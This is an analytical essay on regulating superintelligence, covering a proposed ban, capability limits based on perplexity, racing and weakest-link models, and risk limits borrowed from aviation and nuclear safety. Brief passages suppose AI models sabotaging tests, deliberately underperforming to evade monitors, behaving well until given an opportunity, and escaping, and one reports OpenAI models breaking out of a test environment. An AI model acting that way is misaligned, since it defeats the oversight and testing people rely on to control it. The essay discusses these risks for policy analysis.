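The bill had not become law by early December. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that Sanders introduced it on 3 September, but that day's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called it "forthcoming legislation". If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, the sponsors will have to start again. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. The narrower ban may have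 a better chance, because recursive self-improvement is closer to what Kaplan and others at the labs say they want to avoid.

### A limit that rises with the safeguards

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed looser restrictions in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would agree on those limits and could raise them as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

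The sponsors of the Act want the ban on superintelligence to be permanent. Altman and Brockman would let labs build it in stages, though they write that they would rather never build it than surrender human control. Their first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Without those details, the proposal is closer to a statement of intent than to regulation.

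They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model processes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, the same uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely options.

Perplexity is usually calculated from the loss. For each token in a text that the model didn't see in training, researchers take the probability *p* that the model assigned to that token and compute −ln *p*. The loss is the average of these numbers, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of about 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, and lower numbers mean better predictions.

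Predicting text well can require a lot of understanding. Being able to do physics, for example, helps in predicting the last line of a worked physics problem. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly make use of that intelligence. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores in the hope that other labs would do the same.

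Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute, the measure used in European and Californian law. Developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same compute, and a compute threshold misses those gains. A researcher at the evaluation group METR made this point in a comment that appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Under such a scheme, labs might agree not to train a model with a perplexity below 5 until their monitors could catch 99% of its attempts to sabotage a test. (These numbers are invented.) A lab whose best model scored 5.3 could keep improving it until it reached 5, but would then have to improve its monitors before going further.

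### Kaplan's objections to perplexity

Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but he sees three problems with using loss as a limit. The Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the details.

Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, yet scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

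OpenAI's data support this objection. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A cap just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress that made GPT-5.2 more useful and more dangerous.

Kaplan also thinks labs could easily cheat by changing a model's training so that its loss looked worse while it stayed just as capable. Even honest labs would have trouble comparing scores, because they use different data and divide text into tokens differently. A model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its perplexity per token tends to be higher. Measuring loss per character would fix that problem, but labs would still have to agree on a common test text and keep it out of their training data.

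He also worries that a cap on pretraining could increase risk, because it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

These objections are convincing against a limit based on loss alone. But Pachocki had suggested combining loss with other measurements, so the two scientists disagree less than it first appears. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Those measure the danger more directly but may be harder to trust. A model that is good at evading monitors might deliberately do badly when developers test for that skill.

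Even with better measurement, nobody would know where to set the limit. Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. AI researchers can't calculate a safe level of perplexity the way a traffic engineer can calculate a safe speed for a bend from its curve and the tyres' grip. Showing that safeguards are adequate for the next level raises the same difficulty as proving safety to a licensing body.

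### Objections to a ban, and the replies

A ban has to define what it forbids, and the problems with the Act's definition show that this is hard. A narrow definition might apply only once a system was too powerful to stop, while a broad one might outlaw useful products. The phrase "easily be modified" adds to the uncertainty, because Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 suggests that further training can greatly change a model's abilities.

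Supporters can reply that governments often control ingredients when the final product is too dangerous to wait for. The treaty banning chemical weapons restricts listed precursor chemicals as well as finished weapons. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares would count chips, so inspectors wouldn't have to judge how intelligent a system is. But a safe limit on chips would be harder to set than a list of precursors, because chemists already know which ingredients make a nerve agent. Nobody knows how many chips a superintelligence needs, and the number will probably fall as methods improve, so a safe threshold would have to be so low that it also covered a lot of harmless research.

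Another objection is that a ban gives up large benefits. Altman and Brockman mention faster scientific discovery, new treatments and better defence against cyberattacks. Matthew Barnett proposed a test that assumes advanced AI would soon prevent most deaths. Under that assumption, a ten-year ban would have to cut the risk of everyone dying by nearly seven percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. Bostrom would also count the welfare of future generations, which makes a much smaller reduction in risk worthwhile.

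Supporters of a ban also say that people could keep using existing models and build specialized systems for medicine or science. This reply is reasonable for the October 2025 statement, which concerns only superintelligence. It is weaker for the Act, whose pause covers advanced AI development in general and could last for years if the new agency were slow to write its rules.

A ban might also favour those who ignore it, because careful developers would stop while reckless ones carried on in secret or moved to a country where it didn't apply. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that cheating gains nothing, because the cheater couldn't control what it had built. That would deter only those who believed it, so a government confident that it could control a superintelligence would still have a reason to cheat. If it was right, it could dominate the countries that had complied.

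Within one country, a compulsory limit may help careful companies. Many lab leaders say they can't safely slow down alone and want governments or other institutions to restrain the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI says that pausing its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". A law that also stopped its American rivals would remove much of that disadvantage, whereas under a voluntary cap, the companies that signed would still lose ground to any that refused.

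## Whether the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone

How much it matters if one developer refuses to join a voluntary cap depends on how the risks from different developers add up.

Suppose five developers are building powerful models. Four of them each have a 0.1% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and the fifth, which cuts corners, has a 5% chance. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five avoid disaster is 0.999⁴ × 0.95, or about 94.6%. (These numbers are invented.)

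| What changes | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.4% |
| The careful four halve their risk | 5.2% |
| The fifth halves its risk | 2.9% |
| The careful four become as careless as the fifth | 22.6% |

The fifth developer accounts for nearly all of the original danger, which makes this a weakest-link risk. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated the extreme case with a low-lying island where each family maintains its own stretch of sea wall, so the island is only as safe as the lowest stretch. He contrasted this with a best-shot good such as a vaccine, which only one laboratory needs to develop. He expected less shirking in the weakest-link case, because a family that neglects its stretch floods its own house. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found this pattern in laboratory experiments.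 But an AI developer has more to gain from neglecting safety than a family has from neglecting its wall, because the developer may get ahead of its rivals.

The last row of the table shows where AI differs from the sea wall. If families with high walls let them sink to the height of the lowest, the island would be no less safe, but if careful developers became as careless as the worst one, the risk would roughly quadruple. AI is closer to what Cornes (2007) calls a "weaker-link" good, which lies between a strict minimum and a plain sum. The least careful developer dominates the total only when developers' risks are very unequal. If all five had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would be 4.9% and no developer would contribute more than another. Nobody has measured these risks for real companies. A careless developer also matters much less if its models are too weak to do great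 harm.

Anthropic changed its safety policy in 2026 partly because of this problem. It had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to the industry-wide measures only if it can be confident that the relevant competitors are taking them too. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* judged that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about these constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow, but that the net effect would depend partly on how other companies reacted.

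The example supports Anthropic's position on pausing, since a careful developer that stopped altogether would reduce the total risk by only 0.1 percentage points. But this is no reason for careful developers to relax their precautions, because if one of the four let its own risk rise to 1%, the total would go from 5.4% to 6.2%.

### Why one airline's neglect rarely crashes another's aircraft

An airline that skips maintenance mostly endangers its own passengers and crew. Other airlines still get nearly all the benefit of their own precautions, and a regulator can remove the danger by grounding the airline at fault.

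There are exceptions. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Scotland in 1988 was in a bag checked on another airline and then transferred, as Brookings' *Interdependent Security Implications for Homeland Security Policy and Other Areas* recounts. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, modelled this problem with two airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. Screening costs 95, and a bomb does 1,000 of damage. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of loading a bomb itself, and an unscreened rival has a 20% chance of passing one on. Each airline's expected cost is then:

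| | Rival screens | Rival doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline screens** | 95 | 295 |
| **Airline doesn't screen** | 100 | 280 |

Screening costs an airline less than not screening if its rival also screens (95 against 100), but more if the rival doesn't (295 against 280), because the airline pays for screening and may still lose an aircraft to a bag the rival didn't screen. Both airlines would be much better off if both screened, but if neither does, neither has a reason to start. Kunreuther and Heal conclude that insurance and liability won't necessarily fix this, and that it may take regulation, taxes or an industry body.

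An AI catastrophe would harm every developer, so a careful one faces a similar discouragement. Its precautions help only if nobody else causes a catastrophe first. If a rival has a 5% chance of causing one, the careful developer still gets about 95% of the benefit of its precautions, so the rival's carelessness is a poor reason to give them up. If the rival's chance is 60%, the benefit falls to about 40%. Fatalism about other companies therefore makes sense only for someone who already thinks catastrophe is quite likely.

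### The most optimistic developer decides

Even a careful, well-meaning developer could cause the disaster. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for the world, any of whom can act alone. Each estimates whether an action would do more good than harm, and each makes honest errors. The action happens if even one person overestimates its value badly enough.

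Suppose that releasing a model would do net harm, with a true value of −1, and that each developer's estimate contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that release is a good idea. With *N* developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84^*N*, which is about 50% for four developers, 58% for five and 97% for twenty.

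Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. Liability would not have stopped someone who sincerely expected no damage.

The proposed remedy is for each person to become more reluctant to act alone. They can start by sharing evidence. If they still disagree, each should remember that their own decision matters only when everyone else has decided against acting, which is a sign that they have been too optimistic. In one version of the model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, a person deciding alone should act whenever they estimate the action's value to be above zero, but if four people are each deciding whether to act, each should wait for an estimate above 1.

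The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the usual lesson, and the model gives the essay some support. Having many people who could take a worthwhile action is useful because one of them probably will. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that the problem reverses when any one party can veto a good action, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. A licensing scheme that let any one of five agencies block an AI model would tend to block too many.

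The calculation also assumes that developers make independent errors. But they read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so they probably make some of the same errors. If all five always made the same errors, the chance of a harmful release would be 16%, the same as for one developer.

### How a race makes everyone less careful

In the example with five developers, the careless one adds its own risk and leaves the others unchanged. It may also push them to take more risk themselves. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this:

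- Each of *n* teams has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1.
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between teams.

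Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*), and at that level no team wants to change its safety. If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses full safety.

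The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and *e* is 1, so that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams, each is less likely to win, so it loses less by cutting safety. But more teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With μ (the importance of capability) at 5 and *e* (hostility between teams) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. Less hostility lowers the risk in every case. With five teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the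 risk from 60% to 20%.

The result about information, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues, may not count against making developers disclose more, because each team in their model decides only once and can't respond to a rival that has become more careful. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop at any time but can't restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. If the news travels too slowly or trust is low, both may race until disaster strikes. Together, the two models suggest that developers need proof of a rival's pause much more than they need to know who is ahead. But faster news can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

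At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race with illustrative numbers. Three competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule, set to maximize the labs' joint profits, would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. A lab that slowed down alone would reduce the risk much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. Requiring every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety, instead of 5%, would lower the risk only to 54%, partly because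 the labs would race faster. The 75% comes from an AI Futures Project scenario, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and shouldn't be read as forecasts.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played an experimental race game in pairs. In each round, players chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately but raised the chance of a later setback. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. These findings are exploratory. The planned tests found no significant effect on behaviour from a higher maximum risk or from players' attitudes to risk. The setback also hurt only the player who had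 taken the risk, so the experiment provides evidence about competition but little about a shared catastrophe.

### What the developer itself stands to lose

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has questioned whether unsafe technology can easily make the world much worse. People wouldn't fly if it were too dangerous, and those who fly despite the danger presumably think it's worth it. Accidents do lasting damage to the world mainly when they harm people who don't use the technology. Even then, the more unsafe a technology is, the less reason anyone has to build or use it, and engineers have some incentive to make it safer.

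A global catastrophe would harm AI developers too. If everyone died, the employees of a 5,000-person company would be fewer than one in a million of the victims, but each would still lose their life. An executive who believed that a release had a 5% chance of killing them would need an extraordinary reason to go ahead. At 0.1%, the same executive might accept the risk for a large enough reward, even though a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people means eight million expected deaths. Self-preservation therefore deters developers from large risks that they believe in, but much less from small ones. The threat of financial loss doesn't make up the difference, because a company can't lose more than it is worth.

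Competition weakens the restraint further. The forum essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* argues that companies might keep building superintelligence even if everyone involved recognized that it was pushing humanity towards extinction. A commenter asked why a chief executive who valued survival would keep investing in it. In the example with five developers, the head of a careful company gains only 0.1 percentage points of safety by stopping, so fear of death gives them little reason to stop. The head of the careless company would gain about five points. The commenter's question applies better to that person, but people who cut corners probably don't believe their risk is 5%.

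Garfinkel accepts that people can have reasons to use dangerously unsafe technologies, but only if the technology offers its users large benefits at a small enough risk to themselves, puts outsiders in enough danger, and becomes safer only slowly. He thinks weapons of mass destruction fit these conditions unusually well, because governments place great value on deterring an invasion. During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air, and in 1968 one crashed in Greenland without causing a nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had good reason to want the risk reduced but could do little about it.

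Whether AI meets these conditions depends on what the winner gets. An ordinary software company that comes second still has a business, but if the first developer to build superintelligence could dominate everyone else, coming second might look almost as bad as a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions in which competitors race however large the catastrophe is. This can happen, for example, if a rival would build the same system with the same risk anyway. The developer then faces the same chance of disaster whether it races or stops, so its decision depends only on the prize and not on the size of the disaster.

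*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing isn't in a competitor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. If stopping might persuade a rival to stop, the risk matters again in deciding whether to race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that both sides can be right. In their model, two firms always race when the danger is low, because the extra profit outweighs it. When the danger is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can restrain each other without government involvement. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most capable models until release, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

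So the restraint Garfinkel describes is strongest when the danger is large and everyone can see it. But the firms in this model all know how large the danger is, and developers who disagree about that could still race despite it.

### When failures are linked

The 5.4% total in the first example assumes that the five developers fail independently, but they use similar methods, so their failures may coincide. If each developer's own risk stays the same, this overlap lowers the total, because any one failure is enough for a catastrophe. Five developers at 1% each produce a 4.9% risk if they fail independently and only 1% if they always fail together. Overlap would raise the risk for a reactor's safety barriers, because an accident happens only if they all fail.

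Careful developers could also be less safe than they think if they all rely on the same methods. Suppose all five developers use the standard way of training models to be honest, and there is a 2% chance that it stops working at some level of capability. If that flaw would cause a catastrophe, the total risk rises from 5.4% to 7.3%. The four careful developers would lower the total by only 0.2 percentage points if they halved their separate risks, but by almost a full point, to 6.3%, if their research halved the chance of the shared flaw. This research helps even if the careless developer adopts the better method and changes nothing else.

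Careful developers might also be able to limit the damage from a careless one. In the 2023 talk *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*, Garfinkel listed three ways to reduce the danger: defences, safety knowledge and constraints. As a defence, companies could use trustworthy models to find and repair software flaws before an escaped model exploits them. If such defences stopped half of the fifth developer's failures from becoming catastrophes, the total risk in the original example would fall to 2.9%, the same as if that developer had halved its own risk.

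A common argument for careful companies to stay at the frontier is that defenders may need models about as capable as the one they are defending against. But another company at the frontier also makes the race more intense. In Gan's model, going from two labs to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. To offset that increase, the third lab would have to prevent about three in ten of the catastrophes that the three-way race would otherwise cause.

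## Whether a very small chance of disaster can be limited and checked

The five-developer examples assumed somebody knows whether a company has a 0.1% or a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. In practice, a licensing body would have to estimate that chance, decide how small it must be, and check the developer's figures. Regulators of aircraft and reactors have done this for decades. They set a very small limit and then argue with manufacturers about whether a design meets it. They don't require zero risk, because that would mean grounding every aircraft and closing every reactor.

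### Aviation's limit of one in a billion

Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure in an airliner's systems counts as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually by destroying the aircraft. The chance of each such failure should be about one in a billion or less per flight hour. All the world's jet airliners together take more than a decade to fly a billion hours.

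The figure comes from a short chain of reasoning:

1. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, according to Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training company.
2. About 10% of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allows one such accident per ten million hours.
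3. British officials certifying Concorde assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 system failures that could be catastrophic. Sharing the allowance equally gives each failure one in a billion.

Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts from a 1970s rate of about four accidents per million hours and attributes four per ten million hours to aircraft systems. By that account, meeting the target would have required a fourfold improvement. Whichever accident rate is used, the figure of 100 failures was an assumption. The FAA explains that the British found it impractical to analyse every hazard on Concorde and add up the results, so they divided the total by a round number.

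The limit allows more accidents than it seems to. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they fly 375 million hours in all. A failure exactly at the limit would have a 31% chance of happening at least once in that time. If all 100 possible failures were exactly at the limit, the fleet would suffer about 37 catastrophes. Real airliners do better. In recent years airlines have had roughly one fatal accident per ten million flight hours from all causes, and system failures caused only some of them.

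One reason is that the FAA doesn't rely on the number alone. With very narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is. A calculated chance of one in a billion also isn't enough if experience suggests the failure can happen. The FAA makes separate accident forecasts for aircraft in service, as it did for the 737 MAX after the first crash, rather than treating the calculated figure as a forecast.

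The FAA also restricts these numbers to hazards that engineers can analyze statistically. A pump has a known failure rate because manufacturers have run many similar pumps until they broke. A programming mistake has no such rate, because it is either in the code or it isn't. For complex electronics and software, manufacturers therefore use development assurance, a set of disciplined checks on the requirements, the design and the finished code, and don't claim to have measured a one-in-a-billion failure rate for the software.

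### Safety goals for reactors

The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. They compare the danger from a reactor with the dangers its neighbours already face:

- Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to an average neighbour's risk of dying promptly in an accident. Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the limit comes to 5 in 10 million.
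- The plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. That risk was about 2 in 1,000 a year, so the limit comes to 2 in a million.

Checking these goals directly is hard, because the number of deaths depends on the wind, the evacuation and where people live. NRC staff therefore use a benchmark for an earlier stage of the accident, severe damage to the reactor's fuel. The estimated chance of this, called core damage frequency, is compared with a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. If all 95 American reactors were at that level, there would be a 32% chance of at least one damaged core in 40 years. The NRC tolerates this because the containment building should keep most of the radiation in. Its benchmark for a large release before people can get away is ten times stricter.

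The goals cover deaths and little else. Radiation from the Fukushima accident caused no prompt deaths, but more than 150,000 people left their homes. A reactor could therefore meet both goals and still be capable of an accident that forces people out of a region for years.

### How engineers calculate the chance of a meltdown

Engineers estimate core damage frequency with probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the chances of the failures that lead to a disaster. They list the events that could start an accident, work out which safety systems would have to fail afterwards, and multiply. Here is one sequence, with invented numbers:

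- The plant loses power from the grid once in 25 years.
- Both emergency diesel generators fail on one such occasion in 500.
- The remaining steam-driven pump stops before anyone restores power on one such occasion in 20.

The chance of core damage by this route is 1/25 × 1/500 × 1/20, or 1 in 250,000 a year. A full assessment adds up the chances of thousands of such sequences. Suppose the total is 1 in 50,000 a year, well within the benchmark. If the engineers have left out a kind of flood that submerges all the equipment once in 1,000 years, the true figure is about 50 times higher, and studying the diesels more carefully would not have revealed the omission.

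The Fukushima plant's design allowed for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, its owner, calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but the company treated this as a hypothetical case and did not raise the plant's defences. The wave that arrived in 2011 was about 14 metres high.

The method had an equally awkward start in the United States. In 1975 a team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 for each year a reactor operates. A review panel found in 1978 that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later the core at Three Mile Island partly melted. But the study had identified small leaks and operator error as major dangers, and the accident involved a stuck valve and operators who misread what was happening.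 The team was better at finding weak points than at estimating the total risk, and many engineers still value the method mainly for finding weak points.

### Five melted cores

Reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At a meltdown rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, about two cores should have melted in that time. Five have melted, one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

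Whether this shows that reactors are worse than the benchmark depends on how you count Fukushima:

| Count | Events | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each melted core | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 5% |
| Each accident | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 32% |

The 5% in the table was calculated as if the cores melted independently, but one tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors, so the record is weaker evidence against the benchmark than that figure suggests. Counting Fukushima as one accident is better for judging how often accidents begin, but it doesn't show how much damage one accident can do. For people living near a plant, the useful figure is accidents per site. With two or three reactors at a typical site, 20,000 reactor-years is around 8,000 site-years, so three accidents is about one per 2,700 site-years.

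The estimated rate also depends on which accidents and reactors are counted. The list of five leaves out smaller accidents, such as the melting of some fuel at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, but includes Chernobyl, whose Soviet design the NRC would not have licensed. American reactors alone have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one melted core from the list. That fits a true rate of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, but at the usual 95% confidence level it also fits any rate up to about 1 in 1,050. The American record, though more than half a century long, is still too short to show whether the fleet meets the benchmark or misses it by a factor of nine.

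### Why tests can't prove one in a billion

When the operating record is too short to confirm a very small failure rate, testing can't confirm it either. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, researchers at NASA, showed why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

If a system fails at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is *e*^(−*rT*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below *r*, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a system failing at rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of completing it. That means *e*^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *rT* is about 3. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, *T* is about three billion hours, or 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 34 years, and a single failure or a significant change to the software would mean starting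 again.

Engineers often get around the problem for hardware by combining several parts with modest, measurable failure rates. Three separate computers that each fail once in 1,000 hours would all fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, if their failures were unrelated. Butler and Finelli pointed out that for software, someone would have to prove that the failures are unrelated, which takes as much testing as proving the original figure. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had already given reason to doubt that they are. Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million test cases, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated, because people working apart still find the same parts of a problem difficult.

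An AI developer can gather evidence about rare failures faster than an aircraft maker can. In 2025 OpenAI said that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, so a developer could collect three billion answers in less than two days. If none were dangerous, that would be good evidence that ordinary users get a dangerous answer less than once in a billion times.

Unfortunately, testing three billion answers would provide much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Finding a dangerous answer among them would probably mean trusting another AI model to recognise it. Someone trying to build a weapon, unlike an average user, will keep rewording the request until something works. A model might also behave well until it has an opportunity that no ordinary conversation offers. And the calculation requires test conditions that match the real ones, while the worst scenarios involve powers that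 no responsible developer would give a model for a test.

### Colliders and Martian samples

The NRC's goals are meant to protect people who live near a reactor. A few scientific projects have raised the question of what limit to set when an accident might kill everyone.

In 1999, before a new particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York, some people feared it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical kind of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger, and both pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. From such evidence, Arnon Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 50 million.

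Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone sounded safer than it was. With six billion people alive, it amounts to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious bound from the other group, led by Wit Busza, allowed 60,000 expected deaths. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 people. Kent calculated that, to be consistent with ordinary radiation protection, the chance of disaster would have to be no more than about 1 in 10^15 a year, even without counting future generations.

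Kent criticised the calculated bounds, but Busza's group also had theoretical reasons, which it considered decisive, to think that dangerous strangelets couldn't form. When CERN reviewed the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, its physicists similarly combined theory with observation. They estimated that cosmic rays hitting Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's full research programmes. By themselves, 100,000 safe trials only show that the risk per programme is below about 3 in 100,000, which by Kent's method would still allow some 200,000 expected deaths. The reviewers got much stronger limits from dense stars, which have survived far more collisions.

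Earth's survival alone can't show that cosmic disasters are rare, because nobody could be around to observe an Earth that had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom (2005) avoided this bias by looking at how late the Earth formed compared with other planets. If cosmic disasters often destroyed planets, observers would be more likely to find themselves on one that formed early. They concluded that such disasters strike a planet less than once in a billion years. Advanced AI has no equivalent of cosmic rays or old stars, so its developers can't cite billions of years of similar events in nature that caused no disaster.

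Space agencies can't calculate the chance that samples from Mars would cause a disaster, because nobody knows whether there is life on Mars or what it would do here. In 2012 a panel convened by the European Science Foundation recommended limiting the chance of a release instead, which engineers can work with. It said a mission should have less than a one-in-a-million chance of releasing a single unsterilised Martian particle larger than a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre. The chance of catastrophe would be lower still, since the particle would also have to contain something alive and harmful.

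A limit on escape gives engineers a definite task. For example, designers of a planned sample-return capsule made it land without a parachute, so that the samples' safety wouldn't depend on a parachute opening. AI regulators could similarly limit the chance that a model escapes from its developer's computers, whatever they think it would do after escaping. Such a limit would also be easier to check against experience. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in 2026, so OpenAI clearly wasn't meeting a limit anywhere near one in a million.

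### When the safety argument is wrong

Colliders also prompted the best-known analysis of what a tiny calculated probability is worth. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg observed that when a scientist reports a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, this is the chance if the argument is right. The theory, the model or the arithmetic might be wrong. The full probability has two parts:

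*P*(disaster) = *P*(disaster if the argument is right) × *P*(right) + *P*(disaster if the argument is wrong) × *P*(wrong)

Suppose the argument gives one in a billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. That is a generous assumption, as scientists retract papers and find errors in published calculations all the time. The total then depends almost entirely on what happens if the argument is wrong:

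| Chance of disaster if the argument is wrong | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the middle row, the real risk is 1,000 times the calculated one. Redoing the calculation to get one in a trillion would not noticeably lower the real risk, but adding a separate argument would. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. The risk of disaster from error then falls from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion.

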